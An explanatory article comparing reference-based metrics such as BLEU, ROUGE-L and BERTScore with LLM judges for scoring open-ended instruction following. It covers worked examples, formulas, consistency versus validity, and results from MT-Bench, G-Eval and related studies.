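# How reliable are LLM judges of open-ended instruction following, compared with reference-based metrics?

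## What is open-ended instruction following, and how can it be scored automatically?

Instruction following is the ability of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do what a person asks in ordinary language. Developers measure it to compare models and to train better ones. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because a program can count the answers that match an answer key. An open-ended instruction, such as "suggest a title for this essay", is one that many different answers could satisfy, so nobody can write a key that lists all the good ones. People can score these answers, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use automatic evaluators. The two main kinds are reference-based metrics and LLM judges. Reference-based metrics are formulas that measure how similar an output is to a reference answer, which a person or a model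 wrote in advance. LLM judges are language models prompted to score an output or to choose between two.

Open-ended instructions make up a large part of what people ask chatbots. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short English requests that users had sent to GPT-4. GPT-4o classed 26,070 as allowing many valid answers and 8,817 as having only one, a ratio of about three to one, though the exact split depends on GPT-4o's sorting and the restriction to short requests. More than half of the open-ended requests were for creative writing, and nearly a quarter were for an explanation of a concept.

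### From a date to a car

Instructions vary in how open-ended they are. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects instructions of 11 types, with examples that cover most of the range. One passage in the collection gives October 16, 1846 as the date of the first successful public demonstration of ether in surgery. If a user asks a model to extract that date, only one answer is right. The model might write "16 October 1846", but a few lines of code can convert both forms to the same one.

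Another instruction asks the model to put the sentence "My vegetable garden was eaten by a donkey" into the active voice. The obvious answer is "A donkey ate my vegetable garden", but most readers would also accept "A donkey has eaten my vegetable garden". If the user had asked for a livelier sentence, there would have been many more good answers.

The question "What should I look for when buying a car?" can be answered well in different ways. One good answer might cover safety ratings and running costs, another might begin by asking about the buyer's budget, and a third might be a checklist for the test drive. These answers could share almost no phrases. People also find answers to open-ended questions like this harder to compare. Lyu and colleagues had four raters choose between two answers to each instruction, with ties allowed, and counted how often one rater's choice matched the most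 common choice of the other three. The rate was 73.8% for extraction, 69.9% for rewriting and 62.6% for brainstorming, which includes the car question. Random choices would have matched a little under 50% of the time.

Many instructions also contain a requirement that code can check, even if it can't check the rest of the request. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a test entirely from such requirements, with 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, including word limits, forbidden words and a ban on commas. They contrast these with "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. Code can still fail a response that follows the instruction. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the line in bold, the formatting marks make a plain text comparison fail. Zhou and colleagues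 therefore added a looser check, which strips such marks and also tries the response without its first or last line. This raised the share of requirements that GPT-4 was counted as meeting from 83.6% to 85.4%. The looser check can also pass a response that exceeds its word limit, since removing a line may bring the count within the limit.

Code of this kind is exact, takes little compute, and is worth using wherever it applies. But if someone asks for car-buying advice in under 200 words, a word counter can check only the length of the response.

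### What a single score mixes together

The quality of the advice depends on whether it does everything the user asked, whether it is correct, whether it is specific enough to help this buyer, and how well it is written. Writing quality is the easiest of the four to notice.

Responses often meet some of these criteria and fail others. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a user who wants a technical report summarised in three bullet points. A summary that is accurate but leaves out the report's main limitation is not very useful. One that covers every result in five bullets is useful but breaks the instruction. A third has three bullets and reads well but gets a number wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, all three might get a 3. Raschka prefers to score each criterion separately and to fail a response automatically for certain errors, because an average can hide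 an error serious enough to disqualify it.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) estimated how much different types of error affect the single overall score a person gives a text. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, and a different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the material in the request, lowered it far less. Harmful content and bad grammar had no measurable effect, but they were too rare in this sample for that to mean much. A decent overall score from a person is therefore weak evidence that the facts are right.

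### Three ways to score

Human raters need the instruction, one or two outputs and some guidelines on what to look for, but no reference answer. Lyu and colleagues paid raters $16 an hour and found that a judgement took about three minutes. That makes 80 cents per judgement, or $3.20 when four people compare a pair of answers. At that rate, the 1,752 pairs in the study would have required about $5,600 and 350 hours of work, not counting fees or the screening of candidates. Medical or legal questions may require specialists, who charge more. People also have to read new answers for each new model.

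Reference-based metrics compare the output with at least one reference answer, and most don't use the instruction. The older ones, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that the two texts share, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. Running the formula costs almost nothing. The main expense is the references, but the same ones can be used to score any number of models. Lyu and colleagues hired people to write 4,258 instructions with an answer to each. A reference for the car question is only one of very many good answers. Raschka points out that a formula based on overlap can give copied wording a high score and an equally good answer in other words a lower one.

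An LLM judge needs the instruction, one or more outputs, and a prompt that sets out the task and usually the criteria. A reference answer is optional. Developers pay for a judge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists the April 2026 prices of 21 judge models, which range from 15 cents to $5 per million input tokens. If an instruction, two answers and the judge's prompt total 2,000 tokens, one comparison costs between 0.03 cents and 1 cent, and all 1,752 pairs cost between about 50 cents and $18. A short verdict adds little to this. A judge that reasons at length before answering costs more, but its reasoning would have to be extraordinarily long to cost as much as four people.

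Much of the appeal of LLM judges is their low price, which is an advantage only if they measure the right thing. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) urge some caution about this appeal. They recall that researchers once welcomed Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, as a cheap and scalable source of human judgements, but the quality of the data later declined despite attention checks and screening.

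### Consistent and wrong

Lumen Learning's *Statistical Thinking*, an introductory textbook, illustrates the difference between consistency and validity with a kitchen scale. If the scale is out of adjustment, it gives the same wrong reading for the same amount of cereal every morning. The readings are consistent because they repeat when the same thing is measured again, but they lack validity because they don't show the cereal's actual weight.

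Different kinds of error affect the two properties. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random error makes results vary from one measurement to the next, whereas systematic error shifts them all in the same direction. Averaging reduces random error but not systematic error, so averaging ten weighings of the cereal would not correct for the faulty scale.

An LLM judge that always chose whichever answer came first would likewise be perfectly consistent but useless. No judge that Norman and colleagues tested was that bad, but Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had a milder form of the same problem. When it judged the same pairs again, it nearly always gave the same verdicts, with a consistency score of 0.992 out of 1. Yet when the researchers showed it each pair in both orders, the share of wins for the answer in first place was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Based on consistency alone,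 it would have seemed one of the best judges in the study. Researchers often use "reliability" to mean consistency alone, as in that paper's title, but anyone who wants to rely on an evaluator also needs validity.

Validity is the harder of the two to check because it depends on what the score is supposed to mean. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to the use of LLM judges, treats a measurement as valid when its scores can be meaningfully interpreted in relation to a defined concept. Researchers therefore have to define the concept first, and they often do this badly. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that used LLM judges to score "fluency" on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters used a definition about the grammar and writing of individual sentences. One of the three papers used this definition but muddled it with a term for a speech disorder,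 another wrote its own, and the third gave none. The papers also used different rating scales. All three reported a fluency score, but it isn't clear that they measured the same thing.

### Why people are the yardstick, and why they are a poor one

Researchers usually test an evaluator of open-ended instruction following by comparing it with human preference. People write the instructions and use the answers, so whether they like an answer is close to what the evaluator should measure. Researchers collect people's verdicts on a set of answers, then check how well the evaluator's verdicts match them. A close match is evidence that the evaluator is reliable only to the extent that human preference is itself a good measure of answer quality.

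One reason to doubt that it does is that a single human preference may not exist. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 people about each pair of answers and found that they were often divided. Another is that a confident tone can sway raters. In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and compared the crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer sounded confident. They also rated assertive answers higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.68, although the researchers note that good answers may simply come across as more assertive. The models in that experiment are long out of date, but human raters probably still have this weakness.

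Current judges may even do better than people in some respects. *DSArena* (2026) compares human votes with LLM judges' verdicts on data analysis reports written by AI systems. In 37 comparisons, one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro chose it 68% to 78% of the time. The sample is small, and the comparison is somewhat circular because the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. But if they were right, scoring them by their agreement with people marked them down for choosing the more correct report.

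Agreement with people can also mislead in the other direction. Longer answers are often better because they cover more, so an evaluator that always picked the longer one could match people's choices fairly often. But it would choose wrongly between a padded answer and a short, good one. The central question about any automatic evaluator is whether its score follows the quality of the answer or something that merely tends to accompany quality.

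*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) turns that question into two tests. The verdict should stay the same if an edit leaves the relevant quality alone (invariance), and it should change if a small edit changes that quality (sensitivity). Suppose a 200-word answer to the car question advises the buyer to have a mechanic inspect the car before paying. Rewording the advice should not affect the score. Changing "before" to "after" makes the advice nearly worthless, so the score should fall sharply, but a formula that counts shared words would barely lower it because only one word in 200 has changed.

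## How do reference-based metrics score an answer?

BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore each score how closely an output matches a reference answer, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers built them for translation, summarisation and image captioning, where a good output has to say roughly what the reference says. A good answer to an open-ended instruction can say something quite different from the reference.

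Suppose a user asks for one short sentence naming the most important safety check when buying a used car, and the reference answer is "Check the brakes before you buy". One model replies "Check the radio before you buy", which is useless as safety advice. Another replies "Have a mechanic test how it stops", which is at least as good as the reference.

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU calculates precision, the share of the output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in the reference. Five of the radio answer's six single words are in the reference. So are three of its five two-word runs ("check the", "before you" and "you buy") and one of its four three-word runs ("before you buy"). None of its three four-word runs matches.

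Precision alone is easy to cheat, so BLEU has two corrections. Clipping means that an n-gram can count only as many times as it appears in the reference. Without clipping, the answer "brakes brakes brakes" would have a perfect single-word precision of 3/3. With it, the precision is 1/3. The brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference, which could otherwise score well by containing only a few safe words. The full formula is:

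$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for runs of $n$ words, $N$ is the longest run counted (normally 4), $w_n$ is a weight (normally $1/N$), $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. With equal weights, the exponential part is the geometric mean of the precisions, which is the $N$th root of their product. If any precision is zero, the whole score is therefore zero. The radio answer differs from the reference by only one word, but it has no matching four-word run, so its standard BLEU score is 0.

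This matters little in translation, because BLEU normally adds up the matches over a whole set of sentences before dividing. When researchers score single answers, they usually replace the zeros with small positive numbers, a method called smoothing. Another solution is to count only runs of up to three words. The radio answer then scores the cube root of 5/6 × 3/5 × 1/4, which is 0.5. The mechanic answer shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0.

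BLEU also works with several references. An n-gram then counts if it appears in any of them, and $r$ is the reference length closest to the output's length.

### ROUGE-L

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE, a family of metrics for summaries, in 2004. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. For the radio answer and the reference, it is the five words "check the before you buy". Precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) divide this length by the lengths of the two texts, and the F1 score combines them:

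$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{words in output}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{\text{words in reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Recall matters for summaries because a summary can be accurate and still leave out the main point. The radio answer has a precision and recall of 5/6, so its F1 is 0.83. The mechanic answer again scores 0.

The table adds three more answers, all of them good. BLEU here counts runs of up to three words, and both metrics ignore capitalization and punctuation.

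| Answer | Good advice? | BLEU | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the brakes before you buy | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Before you buy, check the brakes | Yes | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Check the radio before you buy | No | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Check the brakes | Yes | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Have a mechanic test how it stops | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The radio answer is the only bad one, yet it comes third on BLEU and second on ROUGE-L. "Check the brakes" loses almost two thirds of its BLEU score to the brevity penalty, although the user wanted a short sentence. "Before you buy, check the brakes" has the same words as the reference but with the two halves swapped, so the longest common subsequence is only three words.

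### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to give credit for paraphrases. They point out that if the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU gives "people like visiting places abroad" a higher score than "consumers prefer imported cars". They intended BERTScore as a general metric and tested it on translation and image captioning.

BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT to turn each token of both texts into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The same word therefore has different embeddings in different sentences. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity between every token in the output and every token in the reference, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Each token then counts at its similarity to the closest token in the other text:

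$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{1 \le j \le n} (u_i \cdot v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{1 \le i \le m} (u_i \cdot v_j)$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_m$ are the embeddings of the reference's $m$ tokens, and $v_1$ to $v_n$ are those of the output's $n$ tokens. Each embedding has length 1, so the inner product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE-L. In practice the scores fall within a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated the average score $b$ for a million pairs of random sentences, and rescaled each score $s$ to $(s - b)/(1 - b)$. An unrelated pair then scores around 0, and the ranking of outputs stays the same.

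BERTScore could partly correct the mechanic answer's score of zero, because "test" is close in meaning to "check" and "stops" is related to "brakes". But "mechanic" has no close match in the reference and "buy" has none in the answer, which would keep the score down.

It could do much less to correct the radio answer's score. Five of that answer's six words also appear in the reference, in almost the same sentence, so their similarities should be close to 1. If they were exactly 1, and "radio" and "brakes" were each other's closest match with similarity $s$, the score before rescaling would be $(5 + s)/6$. That is at least 0.83 unless $s$ is negative, and $s$ is probably well above zero because both words name parts of a car. The bad answer would very likely still score higher than the good one.

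BERTScore has an option that gives rare words more weight, so "brakes" would count for more than "the". This weighting helped noticeably with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation. It would lower the radio answer's score somewhat. But very common words can also be important, since adding "not" can turn good advice into bad advice.

Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on sentences that differ mainly in word order, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore reached 0.685, ROUGE-L 0.536 and BLEU 0.527. On ordinary pairs of questions the three were much closer, at 0.761, 0.740 and 0.707. Embeddings therefore clearly help with the word-order pairs, but BERTScore still scored the false paraphrase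 higher in almost a third of those comparisons.

### Many good answers, few references

A low score can mean that the answer is bad, or that it is good but different from the reference. The second becomes more likely as an instruction allows more good answers. In *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann, 2024), human raters gave higher scores than ROUGE-L on tasks that called for free-form text, such as suggesting a title, where the references were often a single sentence.

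High scores are also misleading, because a single word can decide whether an answer is right, although texts that share most of their words usually mean similar things. This can happen even when there is only one right answer. One task used by Doostmohammadi and colleagues asks how two sentences are related, with the possible answers "B entails A", "B contradicts A" and "B neutral A". Any wrong choice shares two of its three words with the right one, so it gets a ROUGE-L score of about 0.66. A model that was wrong every time would therefore average about 0.66, which could look respectable next to its scores on other tasks.

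The formulas also leave out the instruction. In another task, models had to reword a sentence and change enough of its words. BERTScore gave higher scores to outputs that kept the meaning, but it did not measure whether enough words had changed. An output that repeated the original sentence would match its meaning perfectly while completely failing the instruction.

### Short answers and better references

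Short answers leave less room for variation. Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that ROUGE-L agreed with human ratings far more often on short-answer tasks than on long ones (0.90 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1). Both the reference and the output have to be short, because an output that wraps a correct two-word answer in a long explanation loses precision.

More references also help, since a good answer can score higher if it resembles any of them. If "Have a mechanic test the brakes" were a second reference in the used-car example, the mechanic answer's BLEU score would rise from 0 to 0.49. The radio answer would still score 0.50, because adding a reference doesn't remove the credit a bad answer gets for matching the original one.

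The quality of the references also matters, and in one test it mattered much more than their number. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had several language models write references for 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with users' choices more than 72% of the time, and with five references this rose to 74.2%. With one reference from a very small model, it was 60.9%, lower than the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer.

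BLEU's task was easier here than in the used-car example, because it only had to put two answers in the right order, even if both scores were low. In one case, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The better answer scored 0.18, which means little on its own, and the other scored 0.10. The gap came partly from the correct figure of 6.1 billion and the headings for the two requested languages, which the better answer shared with the reference. The method worked poorly for mathematics, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

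Imajo, Hirano and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection of references for *A Judge-free LLM Open-ended Generation Benchmark Based on the Distributional Hypothesis*. They wrote 50 short questions in Japanese, such as "What is renewable energy?", and had three large models each generate a million answers to every question. They then removed answers that broke hand-written rules. For example, a clock's hands overlap 22 times a day, so they removed answers that gave 11 or 23. They also removed any answer with a short string of text that appeared in no other answer, on the theory that such strings are often errors. They kept 1,000 of the remaining answers to each question as references.

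The benchmark gives each new answer three scores. "Fluency" measures how common the answer's character sequences are in the references. "Truthfulness" is roughly the share of its three-character sequences that are not very rare in the references. "Helpfulness" is the share of required keywords it contains, such as "temperature" and "resistance" for superconductivity. The average of the three scores correlated at 0.99 with GPT-4o's scores across 50 models.

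That is impressive for a method based on counting characters, but the comparison is with an LLM judge rather than with people. It also uses the average scores of models that ranged from weak to strong, so it doesn't show that the scores of individual answers are right. The "truthfulness" score actually measures how familiar the wording is, so a false answer made of common phrases could score well. Most importantly, the questions call for factual answers of about 100 characters, and the score falls as answers get longer than that. Imajo and colleagues say that their method is limited to questions with constrained answers, and that tasks such as generating ideas would need something more.

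### What the formulas do well

Reference-based metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore use a formula that gives the same input the same score every time, while an LLM judge may not, and the judge's provider can change or withdraw the model. Researchers still have to use the same settings to get comparable scores, because BLEU depends on how the software splits text into words and handles zero n-gram matches, and BERTScore depends on which model supplies the embeddings.

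Formulas are also fast, which makes them cheap to run. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds with BERTScore, using a single graphics card from 2017, and in 5.4 seconds with BLEU. Chang and colleagues report that BLEU is up to 48 times as fast as a reward model with 8 billion parameters. That speed is useful when a developer has to score huge numbers of outputs, as Chang and colleagues did when they used BLEU to train models.

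People can also inspect the rule. If the radio answer gets 0.83, anyone can list the five matching words and see what went wrong. BERTScore is harder to inspect because nobody can read an embedding directly, but people can still see which tokens it paired and how similar they were. An LLM judge can explain its verdict, but the explanation may not describe what produced the verdict.

A reference-based score reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the reference, not a judge model's preferences. If the writer likes headings, long explanations or a particular opening, outputs that have them will score higher. When a language model writes the references, the score partly measures how closely an output resembles that model's writing. Using several references by different writers reduces this bias.

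### Trained comparers

Researchers can also train a small model to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference. One example is BERT-as-a-Judge, which Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues published in April 2026. It takes a question, a model's answer and a reference, and produces a probability that the answer is correct. Despite its name, it is not an LLM judge in the usual sense, because it has only 210 million parameters and writes no text.

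Its training data came from about a million such sets of three texts. A larger language model, Nemotron Super v1.5, labelled each answer as correct or incorrect. Eleven people checked a sample, and their 3,212 labels agreed with the model's 97.5% of the time.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared it with the usual pattern matching on 15 tests, using answers from 36 models. They told the models to finish with "Final answer:" and used code to extract whatever followed. They then scored the extracted answers by exact match on multiple-choice tests, with ROUGE-L on questions about a passage, and with a program that recognises equivalent expressions on mathematics tests. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched Nemotron's.

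| Type of test | Pattern matching | BERT-as-a-Judge | BERT-as-a-Judge without the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0 | 89.2 | 84.2 |
| Mathematics | 87.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

Pattern matching failed partly because models ignored the required format, as Llama 3 70B did in more than 60% of its mathematics answers. Gemma 3 models nearly always used the format when answering questions about a passage, but pattern matching still underestimated their accuracy by 12 to 31 percentage points, often because their answers were too wordy to match the reference. These errors also changed the rankings. Qwen 3 32B fell about 18 places out of 36 in the multiple-choice tests.

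BERT-as-a-Judge avoids most of these errors and takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. It did about as well as the best LLM judges in the study, but those were open models of up to 32 billion parameters, far from the strongest now available. Nemotron supplied both the training and test labels, so the percentages measure how well the small model reproduces a larger model's verdicts, including some of its mistakes. Removing the question made little difference except for questions about a passage (last column), which suggests that the small model mainly compares the answer with the reference.

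Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues restricted their study to English tests with checkable answers and left summarisation and instruction following to future work. Extending the method to those tasks would take more than new training data, because the evaluator would have to judge each answer against the user's request as well as the reference. An answer to a mathematics problem is wrong if it disagrees with a correct reference, but car-buying advice can have nothing in common with the reference and still be good.

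## How does an LLM judge reach a verdict, and why are judges used?

A short program fills a template with the user's instruction and one or more answers, sends the text to the LLM judge, and extracts the verdict from the reply.

### One judge call, step by step

A template in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains the usual parts of a judge prompt. Its first instruction is to act as an impartial judge and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. It then lists the criteria: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also includes instructions to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The program then inserts the user's instruction and the two answers, with labels that mark where each answer starts and ends. In the used-car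 example, answer A could be "Check the radio before you buy", and answer B "Have a mechanic test how it stops".

Developers choose how much detail to put in the prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models the correct answers to 600 hard exam questions and asked them to mark another model's answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers determined most of the correct marks by a vote among the judges themselves. The wording of the prompt hardly changed the judges' accuracy, but it did affect which mistakes they made. With more detailed prompts, the share of mistakes that consisted of accepting a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points.

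The next step, reasoning, is optional. Zheng and colleagues' template asks for a short explanation before the verdict. Because a language model generates each token from the text before it, an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Many current models also reason at length before they start their reply. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) measured the effect on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. Reasoning raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1% for GPT-5.6 and from 65.6% to 84.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. With reasoning, a typical judgement by Qwen3.5-4B took almost two minutes on a laptop.

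Some recent judges write no text. JEV, a commercial service, returns only a probability for each allowed verdict. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found that JEV was within about two percentage points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality, safety, and whether a supplied text supported an answer, but 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles. Reasoning therefore seems to matter most when the judge has to work out the right answer itself.

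Finally, the program has to find the verdict in the reply, a step called parsing. Zheng and colleagues' template asks for A, B or C (a tie) in double square brackets, and the program searches for that pattern. In one of their tests, up to 3.8% of replies from GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model had the wrong format, but none of GPT-4's did. Newer judges often return their verdicts in JSON, a format that programs can read easily. Researchers still have to decide how to treat unreadable replies. Li and colleagues counted them as errors, which is stricter than leaving them out.

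### Pairwise, pointwise and reference-guided judging

In pairwise comparison, the judge decides which of two answers is better. This suits open-ended instructions because the judge doesn't need an absolute standard for a good answer. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 per question when comparing 10 models to 1,225 when comparing 50. Many benchmarks avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline model. Researchers also often have the judge compare each pair twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. This limits position bias but doubles the number of judgments.

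In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. This takes only one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss small differences between answers. They also expect pointwise scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes.

The rating scale also affects the verdict. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate how toxic sentences were on four different scales. When converted to a scale from 1 to 7, the judges' ratings on the −3 to 3 scale averaged 0.31 points higher than people's. They suspect that the judges treated 0 as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the problem.

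Reference-guided grading adds a reference answer to the prompt and tells the judge to compare the answers with it. It can be combined with either of the other formats. The judge can also write the reference, in a separate call. Subramanian used a narrower version in which the judge checks only whether an answer's conclusion agrees with the reference, which works for an exam question but not for car-buying advice.

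### How G-Eval turns probabilities into a score

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known form of pointwise scoring. The prompt describes the task and defines one criterion, such as the coherence of a news summary, scored from 1 to 5. The model first writes evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's main points and checking that the summary presents them in a logical order. A program then adds these steps to the prompt, followed by the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the score.

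Liu and colleagues noticed that models nearly always gave whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, and that one number, such as 3, often dominated. Many summaries of different quality therefore got the same score. But before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, including each of the five numbers. G-Eval uses these probabilities to calculate a weighted average:

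$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i) \times s_i$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the possible scores and $p(s_i)$ is the probability of each. Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two summaries:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 3.35 |
| Second summary | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.75 |

The most likely score is 3 for both summaries, so an ordinary judge would probably rate them equally. The weighted score separates them because the judge assigned more probability to 4 than to 2 for the first summary, and more to 2 than to 4 for the second.

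GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores for each summary and estimated each score's probability from its share of the samples. If 12 of the samples were 3, seven were 4 and one was 2, the summary's final score would be their average, 3.3.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings on SummEval using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.514, and 0.502 without the weighting. With GPT-3.5, the weighting helped more, raising the correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. ROUGE-L reached only 0.165, so most of G-Eval's lead came from having a language model read the summaries rather than from the weighting. They tested only summaries and dialogue, and note that free-form instructions may need criteria that adapt to what each user wants.

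### What a judge can recognise

In the used-car example, BLEU and ROUGE-L gave the mechanic answer a score of 0. But an LLM judge has the request in its prompt, and it has learned from its training text that brakes stop a car and that a radio has little to do with safety. A capable judge should therefore prefer the mechanic answer to the radio answer.

A judge can also detect when a small change reverses the meaning. "Do not check the brakes before you buy" contains the whole reference, so its ROUGE-L score is 0.86, but it is terrible advice. Because the judge is given the request, it can also detect that an answer is three paragraphs long when the user asked for one short sentence.

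An LLM judge's verdict is limited by the model's knowledge and the information in the prompt. If an answer mentions a brake recall announced last week, a judge without web access can't verify that the recall is real. If the prompt includes a summary but not the original article, the judge can't check what the summary left out. A reference-based metric partly avoids this problem when the reference is good, because the reference contains the needed information.

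A judge can misjudge answers to a problem it can solve itself. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, someone buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The total is $280, but the two answers GPT-4 had to judge were $115 and $295. GPT-4 correctly worked out the subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, then added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. When asked the question on its own, it answered $280, so the wrong answer in the prompt had apparently misled it. In a small test with ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements, but in only three when the prompt included a solution it had written separately.

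### MT-Bench and the case for judges

Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study did much to establish LLM judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. In one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. The researchers then collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and had GPT-4 judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers.

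On first-turn pairs where neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures are the source of the common claim that LLM judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other.

The "over 80%" figure leaves out ties, and the researchers also counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order changed. That removed over a third of the comparisons, probably including many of the hardest. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, while people agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the second turn, the figures were 66% and 67%. GPT-4 therefore agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, whether or not ties are included, but "over 80%" describes only the clearer cases.

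Agreement also depends on which models are compared. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were similarly good, and almost always when one was much better. A set that includes both GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B has many easy pairs, which raises the overall agreement rate. Some agreement also happens by chance, and Norman and colleagues found that correcting for this lowers judges' agreement figures on MT-Bench by 34 to 41 percentage points.

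Zheng and colleagues also showed human raters GPT-4's verdict when it differed from their own. The raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4's verdicts may have reflected things the raters had missed, but a well-written explanation can also persuade people of a wrong verdict.

A second test used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where users ask their own questions. GPT-4 agreed with 87% of the votes excluding ties and 64% including them. Its agreement with people therefore extended beyond the 80 questions and the graduate students.

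### Benchmarks built around a judge

Other researchers soon built larger benchmarks that use a judge in place of human raters.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Baseline | Judge's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | Probability that the tested model's answer is better |
| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts from users | An early GPT-4 | Preference on a 5-point scale |
| WildBench | 1,024 tasks from users | Three models of different strength | Preference on a 5-point scale, or a score from 1 to 10 |

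AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities into a win rate. A win rate of 30% means the judge is expected to prefer the model's answer to the baseline's on 30% of the instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that used GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge, and adds a correction for length bias.

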